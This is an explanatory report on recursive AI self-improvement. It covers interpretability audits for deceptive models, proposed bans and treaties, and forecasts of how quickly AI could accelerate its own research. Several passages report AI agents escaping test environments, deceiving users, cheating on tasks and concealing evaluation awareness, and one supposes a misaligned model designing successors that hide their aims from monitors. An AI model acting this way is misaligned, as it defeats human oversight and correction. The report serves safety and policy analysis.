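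Nanda still wants companies to use interpretability as one layer among several, because it can go wrong in different ways from behavioural tests. He also favours reading and editing models' written reasoning. Later in 2025 his team gave up trying to understand models completely and turned to tasks on which it could measure progress. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summed up Nanda's position as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

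In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader replied that companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, so a real model's internals could be more reliable evidence than its answers, even if answers seem informative in academic experiments. Nanda agreed in principle. The results on evaluation awareness have since supported this argument, because they repeatedly showed that models suspected they were being tested without saying so.

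Another reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part alone and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. A critic replied that existing explanations account for about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. Nanda added that many individually harmless pieces could still behave unexpectedly in combination.

A researcher who works on control measures largely agreed with Nanda but put less trust in written reasoning, and doubted that evidence from activations would persuade others that a model was deceptive. That matters if a company has to delay an expensive project because of such evidence. Steering experiments could help, since a change in behaviour is easier to show to a board or regulator than a pattern of numbers.

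Sheshadri and colleagues' results support Nanda's view that interpretability is no better than clever behavioural tests at finding hidden aims. But he made an exception for a world where huge numbers of AI systems do interpretability research, and said he could not predict what they might achieve. RSI could create that world. It would then matter whether AI advanced interpretability faster than it changed the models being interpreted.

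### When AI changes the design

Interpretability tools built for one model do not automatically work on its successor. A probe's weights and an autoencoder's dictionary are fitted to a particular model's activations, which retraining can change. If the successor has the same basic architecture, researchers can refit the tools using a known procedure. This takes time and computing power, but a waiting period could provide the time.

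Most of today's language models are transformers, and researchers have developed interpretability tools mainly on them. An AI system searching for a more efficient design might replace the transformer altogether. Barez and colleagues list extending interpretability methods to other architectures among the field's open problems.

Some interpretability methods should carry over to a new network better than others. A probe needs only activations and labelled examples, so researchers could build one for almost any neural network. They could also steer a new network if its concepts still corresponded to directions in the activations. Circuit tracing depends more on how one part of a network passes information to another, so researchers might have to redevelop it from scratch when the new model was already able to start work.

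The feature atlas is a partial answer because it helps auditors look for what is new in a model. They keep a dictionary of features from familiar models, fit it to the new model using neutral text, and focus on whatever the dictionary can't explain. In the published test, this worked on two models outside the reference panel, Mistral and Qwen. However, a radical redesign might leave so much unexplained that auditors would miss a misaligned aim among the harmless differences.

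The most worrying case is a new design that moves more reasoning out of text and into internal computation. Developers would lose much of what they learn from written reasoning just as their interpretability tools became less reliable. A model could propose such a design because it runs faster or, if misaligned, to hide its successor's aims. Companies could guard against this loss of oversight by not using a new architecture for AI research until their tools had passed known-answer tests on it.

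### What would justify clearing a model

Nobody has established a standard for clearing a model to build its successor. Nanda tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. An audit could meet that threshold on its own only if it missed at most one dangerous model in a thousand.

Demonstrating such a low miss rate takes many trials. If auditors examine *n* independent models with planted aims and miss none, they can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A perfect score on 56 models, the number in *AuditBench*, would show only that the rate is below about 5.2%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need to examine about 3,000 models without a miss.

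The difference grows over repeated generations. If a new misalignment arises in each of ten successive models, a 5% miss rate gives a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, that at least one goes undetected. With a 0.1% miss rate, the chance is about 1%.

The choice of trials matters as much as their number. Auditors should not know which models have planted aims, and the set should include harmless models so that the trials also measure false alarms. The planted aims should come from several kinds of training, including training to evade the interpretability tools. The models should match the candidate's architecture and approximate size. Some should have problems that arose naturally, since auditors most need to find those.

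The candidate itself would then have to pass in its final form. Auditors would sample its ordinary work as well as flagged transcripts. They would also suppress its awareness of tests, which should make its behaviour no worse than an unrelated change of the same size does. At least one tool should come from people who do not depend on the candidate or related models. The company should never have used that tool in training, because repeatedly correcting a model until it passes a scan may leave faults that the scan cannot detect.

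No audit published by December 2026 comes close to this standard. But companies can already use interpretability to hold a model back, because a single well-confirmed sign of sabotage would be reason enough. Even a model that met the standard should still be monitored, since auditors can measure their miss rate only on the kinds of misalignment they thought to test for.

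## The case for prohibition

If nobody can show that a model is safe enough to build its successor, the simplest response is not to let any model do it. Supporters of prohibition object that thresholds, waiting periods and monitoring all let companies keep moving towards systems that nobody knows how to control.

### Why supporters want a ban

The argument starts with how companies train their models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traced the summer's escapes and cyberattacks to ordinary training methods. A model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where some of the rewards depend on the approval of human raters, whom it can flatter or deceive. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a model may behave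 as if it had these aims even though nobody specified them.

A more capable model is better at finding ways to achieve its goals, including goals nobody intended. Bengio therefore thinks the misbehaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow, unless companies change how they train their most advanced models. He offers this as a set of hypotheses, and the evidence for a steady trend is mixed. In peralice's small test, for example, Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts less often than Fable 5.1.

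Developers have not solved easier versions of the problem either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Jan Leike, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, announced in January 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun at Anthropic, but cautioned that "alignment is not solved".

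Supporters also argue that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, say nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. They would halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because AI far beyond human ability might follow within months or a few years. A company that waits for clear evidence of danger could get it too late.

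Governments often improve safety rules after an accident, which works only if people are still in charge afterwards. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, cyberattacks and engineered diseases that people might cause with AI, but they do not expect it to recover from AI that could permanently take power from people. In a September 2026 open letter to countries and AI developers, UN human rights chief Volker Türk warned that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

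Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The 10% figure is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI better than people at every task, so most evidently gave a lower figure. But the comparison with nuclear safety would also hold at a lower figure, since few people would accept a reactor with even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

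Other safeguards also need people to have time to act. Someone has to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, read the monitor's warnings or adapt the interpretability tools to a new model. Even with people in charge, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breakout in July, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). In full recursive self-improvement, a system might train several successors before anyone examined the first.

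A waiting period is a partial exception because it gives more time for testing. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's proposed waits are too short and would let companies "get dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams (2026) reports. If they are right, more time for testing helps much less.

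Together these arguments make a strong case against full RSI. They are weaker against AI research that people still direct and understand, and supporters of prohibition disagree about how much of that research to stop.

### Four kinds of ban

Bengio and the US congressman Ro Khanna want to outlaw full RSI. Türk and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, want to limit RSI until research makes it safe. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one in a US bill. MIRI's treaty would also ban research that leads to superintelligence.

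| Proposal | What it would stop | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Khanna | Full RSI | Open-ended; Khanna has used both "pause" and "ban" | By implication, assurance that people would keep control |
| Türk and the Future of Life Institute | Some or all RSI | Until research makes it safe | Completion of that research |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
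| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Permanent ban, temporary pause | Nothing for the ban; a working regulator with clear rules for the pause |
| MIRI treaty | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | Potentially decades | Solutions to the critical alignment problems |

Bengio proposes the narrowest ban. According to BOL News, he argues that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if this could put them beyond meaningful human oversight. Amodei also opposes full RSI, but Bengio would put more of the burden of proof on companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called for licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well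 as to release.

Khanna responded to Amodei's first essay on pacing by demanding that companies "stop, ban self-improving AI". The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) also quotes his narrower explanation that he objects to AI that can improve itself and exceed human capability to the point where people lose control. He would add criminal penalties and legal liability for developers whose AI breaks the law.

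Türk considers voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, endorses Türk's call for countries to press companies to immediately limit RSI until researchers have made it safe. He also wants governments to invest in hardware that could help verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

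"Limit" in this proposal could mean a small reduction or a complete stop. The Future of Life Institute has since taken a harder line on Anthropic. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, urged the company to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

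The October 2025 statement, whose signatories include Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, sets two conditions for lifting its ban. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public would have to strongly support its development. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both conditions in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition, and a determined minority of scientists could keep the first from ever being met.

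*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026) goes further by making the ban permanent. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

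The bill's official summary defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Scher and colleagues use the word only for AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A regulator could reasonably decide that the best models of December 2026 already meet the bill's definition, in which case the agency would have to oversee their destruction.

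The summary's second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This is closer to what supporters fear, but it is hard to test safely. In its press release, Sanders's office includes AI that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, but in the summary it has the agency supervise removal of that ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, so its final wording might settle these points.

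### What the treaty would stop

MIRI's proposal is the most detailed. It is set out in Scher and colleagues' paper and in a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article I of the draft forbids countries from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to. Countries must also prevent activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows which further advance would produce it.

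*Article IV* limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also prohibits using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is later work on an existing model, such as reinforcement learning.

A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must have its government report the run to an international agency before training starts. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the computation. The agency's staff must have supervised access to the data. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the developer can start, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes, subject to appeal. It can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. Runs below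 10²² operations do not need a report or approval.

These limits are low by the standards of frontier AI. A leading chip from 2025 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about two months to reach 10²², and a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in about six days. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new model on that scale would use about four times the 10²⁴ limit. People could still use existing models.

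A limit on computation alone would become weaker over time, since better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a run at the limit would after three years produce a model that now takes 27 times as much computation. *Article VIII* therefore restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods for making frontier models, if they would improve capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use
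- training spread across many locations, or designed for widely available hardware
- approaches to AI beyond machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could do controlled work if their government monitored it and made it available for review. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish banned work. The agency could move the boundary between the two as circumstances changed.

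A rule against publishing ideas would face legal trouble in some countries. The draft's notes compare the rule to the secrecy that US law imposes on nuclear weapons research. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. AI research would be a harder case, because far more people do it and much of it has ordinary commercial uses.

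### Three test cases

The proposals differ most clearly in how they treat specific pieces of work, such as the following three. In the first, an engineer asks a model to fix a bug that keeps crashing a training run. In the second, a researcher chooses ten ways of rewarding a model and has a hundred agents run the experiments to compare them. In the third, an AI system decides what its successor should be, designs it and trains it without asking anyone.

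| Proposal | Fixing the bug | Running the chosen experiments | Picking and training a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on full RSI | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Limit on RSI | Depends on the limit | A likely target | Stopped until research makes it safe |
| October 2025 statement | Legal unless the project aims at superintelligence | Legal unless the project aims at superintelligence | Unclear if the successor is not superintelligent |
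| Sanders and Casar bill | Stops during the pause if it serves advanced AI; then up to the agency | Stops during the pause if it serves advanced AI; then up to the agency | Stops during the pause if it serves advanced AI; possibly illegal afterwards |
| MIRI treaty | Legal for a simple repair to a permitted run | Controlled or banned if the aim is a better frontier model | Illegal for frontier models |

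Fixing the bug raises the fewest problems, but under the treaty a repair that also made training more efficient might count as restricted research. A limit on RSI could also cover the repair, because the Future of Life Institute uses the term broadly. The institute cites the amount of code Claude writes as evidence that Anthropic's "recursive loop is in full swing".

The experiments are the most important case, since companies already work this way. Anthropic rated none of its AI R&D in August as fully autonomous, so a ban on full RSI would have stopped none of it. A lab could automate more and more experiments and multiply its speed while a person still chose the questions, or even just approved a list that a model had written. Bengio's requirement of meaningful oversight would prevent this only if the law required that person to understand the work, perhaps through comprehension audits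 like those Bodkin and colleagues proposed.

The treaty would restrict research on better ways to make frontier models, whether people or agents did it. This closes the loophole, but it also makes the treaty much more burdensome, because it would stop ordinary human research that has nothing to do with RSI.

The signatories of the October 2025 statement would ban the development of superintelligence. This leaves a gap when a system trains its own successor, because the successor might be only slightly better than the system that built it. The signatories could reply that nobody knows where such a loop would end, so starting one already amounts to developing superintelligence. The bill's wording may cover this case more directly, since a system that could soon build a superintelligent version of itself is arguably one that someone could "easily" modify into a superintelligence.

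Even the treaty would let a system train small successors with fewer than 10²² operations, and nobody would have to report it, provided the system did not improve the methods behind frontier models.

A ban on full RSI would thus address misalignment that passes unseen from one model to the next, with little disruption to today's research. It would do much less about AI progress accelerating while people remain nominally in charge. Addressing that would take a strict limit on RSI, the bill's pause or the treaty, each of which would require far more checking than a company's promise to keep a person involved.

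### Medical and scientific benefits

The most serious objection to the broader bans is that people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

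Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their agreement, the world would forgo beneficial capabilities, industry would lose money, the US would give up its lead in AI, and sensitive information could leak to inspectors. They still favor the agreement because they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. In the meantime, doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI. Under Article IV, two-thirds of the treaty's executive council could approve exceptions for medical technology, even above 10²⁴ operations.

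A medical exception would work well for a model that only predicts protein folding. It would be harder to grant for a general model that reads papers, forms hypotheses and plans experiments, because those skills are also useful for AI research. If most of the medical benefit depends on such general models, the exception would preserve only a small part of it.

Bengio proposes a different kind of AI for this work. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* reported in April 2025 that he has long advocated "scientist AIs" that have no goals of their own but could still help with medicine and climate change. A paper summarised on his website describes a system trained to estimate how probable statements are, given the evidence. The system could predict an agent's actions without choosing its own outputs to achieve a goal.

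LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, received C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* in The Straits Times. The money makes this a serious research programme, but Bengio's safety argument is still theoretical. Even a harmless predictor could become part of a dangerous system if someone used it to choose an agent's actions. A predictor may also be less useful than an agent that can run a long series of experiments.

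A rough calculation shows why the length of a ban matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would quickly prevent half of those deaths. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 800 million lives. A delay of less than about 27 years would therefore save more lives than it lost, provided it removed the whole risk. With a 1% risk, the break-even point would fall to less than three years.

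The calculation leaves out future generations, whose survival would justify a far longer delay. It also assumes that the ban works fully. If it removed only half of a 10% risk, the break-even point would be about 13 years. Someone can therefore support a ten-year ban and reasonably oppose a permanent one.

### Safety research under a ban

Prohibition could also slow the research that would make it unnecessary. Amodei's objection to a slowdown in 2023 could apply again. If companies stopped at today's models, researchers might spend years on problems that turned out differently in more capable ones. They would also lose the help that more capable AI could give their research.

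Prohibitionists can answer that current models provide plenty to study, since they already deceive users, cheat on tasks and escape from test environments. *Article IV* also allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Bengio wants researchers to develop different training methods rather than only study systems trained with today's, and it would make little sense to keep building more powerful models with today's methods while that work is under way.

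The treaty's effect on safety research would depend on how the agency classified each project. Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision used small models, so the agency might not have objected to the amount of computation. But a method that helps a weaker teacher bring out a stronger model's abilities could also improve frontier models. The agency might monitor such work or forbid it, and researchers would need to know which before spending years on it.

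The Future of Life Institute proposes a limit that would last until research made RSI safe. Some of the fastest safety research now uses AI agents to run experiments, so a strict limit on those agents would delay the results needed to lift the limit. Exempting safety research would help, but companies could then relabel capabilities work as safety work, as they could under Amodei's waiting period.

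Under the Sanders and Casar bill, superintelligence would remain illegal even if researchers solved alignment, unless Congress changed the law. That could deny people enormous benefits for no good reason. It would also prevent a company from ending the ban by persuading a regulator that its own model was safe. Prohibitionists see judging a model's safety as the decision they least trust anyone to get right.

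## How fast the loop could run and how much warning it would give

Thresholds, monitoring and audits are useful only if a company has time to add safeguards or stop between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself. Supporters of prohibition expect that time to be short.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that once AI agents do the research, progress that would take many years at the current rate will take months. Whether this happens depends on how much AI already speeds up the work and on whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

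### Anthropic's pace in 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the first of these questions inside Anthropic. The company showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained its models, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and counts of merged code. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which did not cover particularly sensitive topics. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models.

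The unreleased models were essential to the study. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so researchers relying on public releases could not have included them at the time.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

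A company can also get better models by spending more on training, but METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI's share grew over the year, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

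METR gives reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. The index also concentrates on tasks that a program or another model can grade. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated how much difference a new model makes in practice. The METR team disagreed about how to weigh these points.

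The most serious of these doubts is about the focus on gradable tasks, because much of research has no automatic grader. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. If the same gap exists in AI research, a doubled rate on benchmarks could go with a much smaller gain in the work that produces new models.

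ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

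The lab in the earlier example triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency in a normal year, so it needs an 81-fold combined gain in one year to double its pace. If training compute still triples, the algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must speed up by about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration AI caused.

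Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If the lab has no extra computing power for experiments, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

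A tenfold gain in this sense would be as if every researcher could fit ten days of thinking, coding and meetings into one. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve it, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

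The two figures agree surprisingly well, but neither is solid. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview in the spring, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Cotra's figure is very sensitive to METR's. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, the same reasoning would require only about 2.6 times as much labour, before any allowance for harder ideas. With an acceleration of 3 times, it would require 25 times as much.

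The low end of that range fits a July estimate by Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, based only on the amount of code. Kwa argued that if Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code of the same quality as before, standard economic models would imply that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed. A twofold or threefold gain is therefore easier to defend than a tenfold one.

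### Evidence from other measurements

Faster researchers soon have more ideas than they can test, so their lab benefits from an AI that learns more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight new, open-ended research problems. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. It could continue until it had used 40 hours on a leading AI chip or 120 hours in total. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

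At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. A model that reached the same score with half the experimental computing power would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, and each of its attempts cost roughly a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead over the experts could be small.

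The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But when Sherburn measured final scores instead, the rate of improvement had not changed, with a doubling every 14.6 months. Perhaps newer models reach a good result much sooner without getting much further. That would help a lab that is short of computing power, but it is weaker evidence that models will make discoveries people could not. *TasteVal* also gave every model its research problem, so it did not test whether models can choose a research direction, which people at Anthropic and OpenAI still do.

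Public models provide a check that does not depend on one company's data. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it the following week, so the leading developers are reaching similar levels.

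One or two models above a trend line do not establish a new slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

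When an acceleration is new, its estimated size also depends heavily on the chosen starting point. In April, Anthropic calculated that if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth on its trend had increased by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, the factor was 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. METR's later figure uses more models and is more reliable, but it still covers only a year.

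AI capabilities may become harder to measure just as measuring them becomes more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### When one improvement speeds up the next

A doubled pace is much more dangerous if it leads to a further doubling. A simple model shows when that would happen. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *I* be all the research effort to date. Then

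*S* = *I*^*r*

where *r* is the return on research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency. If *r* is 2, it quadruples efficiency. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that its effort grows in proportion to *S*, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

To double *S*, the AI researchers must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, that is about 1.78 times as much. But the researchers have become twice as productive, so the doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the last.

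If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| Return on research (*r*) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All later doublings combined with these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 38 months | 55 months |
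| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 20 months | 20 months |

Below 1, AI keeps improving its own software, but each step takes longer than the last. Above 1, the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would take a finite time. Nothing real can keep doubling forever, so within 55 or 20 months progress must hit some limit that the model leaves out. The important question is how far AI would get before reaching that limit.

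The model also shows how much warning a threshold would give. When *r* is above 1, the time left is inversely proportional to the current speed. Half of the total time remains when software efficiency is improving at twice its original rate, and a fifth remains when it is improving at five times that original rate.

| Return on research (*r*) | Time left at twice the original speed | Time left at five times the original speed |
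|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 4 months |

These figures treat software progress as the whole of AI progress, so they are only a rough guide to the companies' thresholds. But they suggest that if *r* is 2, a halt at fivefold speed could come too late, because OpenAI's framework requires a lab to sustain that speed for "several months" first. A threshold at double speed would leave ten months if someone noticed at once. In practice, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A similar delay would use up more than a third of those ten months.

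Estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show which row of the table applies. In 2025, Forethought's researchers gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. We should expect the loop to fade if *r* is at the bottom of that range, and an explosion that leaves almost no time to respond if it is at the top.

### Computing power and other bottlenecks

The largest omission from this model is computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. One way to include this limit is a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

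rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

R&D compute is the computing power a company uses to test ideas. If AI labour doubles but R&D compute stays the same, research goes only about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55).

If this figure is used in the feedback model and *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 1.46 = 1.22 times as long as the last, so the loop slows down. Even with *r* = 2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and the total time rises from 20 months to nearly 15 years. The doublings get shorter only if *r* is above about 1.8. An intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips therefore requires much higher returns on research than in the simple version of the model.

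But companies do not have a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to give its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive, since new ideas have to be tested. After allowing for this growth, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. This does not conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can spend more on experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

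The growth in R&D compute may not count as a separate cause, since Anthropic bought it because AI was useful. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because if extra chips produced much of the speed-up, further acceleration will need still more of them, and companies can't build data centres as quickly as they can copy software.

METR looked for such limits and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. *TasteVal* offers some support for the conclusion, since a model that learns twice as much from each experiment in effect has twice the computing power for experiments. If that multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would greatly weaken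 the limit in Tadepalli's formula. However, the trend in final scores has not changed, which is a reason to doubt that the gain would be so large.

The model also assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In reality, a lab has to train a new AI model first. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished a month or two apart, and a large run with proper testing could easily take longer. Training time limits how fast the loop can run, but a lab that doubled its efficiency once a month would still multiply it by about 4,000 in a year.

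People can be a tighter bottleneck. If they must do 10% of the work at their old speed, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes the rest instantly. If their part shrinks to 1%, the limit rises to a hundred times. A company can raise this limit by letting AI take over the remaining decisions, so a company in a hurry has the most reason to remove the people who provide the most oversight.

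Forecasts of when AI will automate AI R&D changed considerably during 2026. In February, a simple model by Kwa predicted 99% automation in about 2032. By November, the writer Benjamin Todd had extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027, as thezvi reports. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. These changes show that several well-informed people underestimated the pace, but they are not good evidence for any particular date. Todd's extrapolation depends on a few months in which Claude's share of the work rose steeply, and such curves often flatten as only the hardest tasks remain.

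### Why the loop might stay slow

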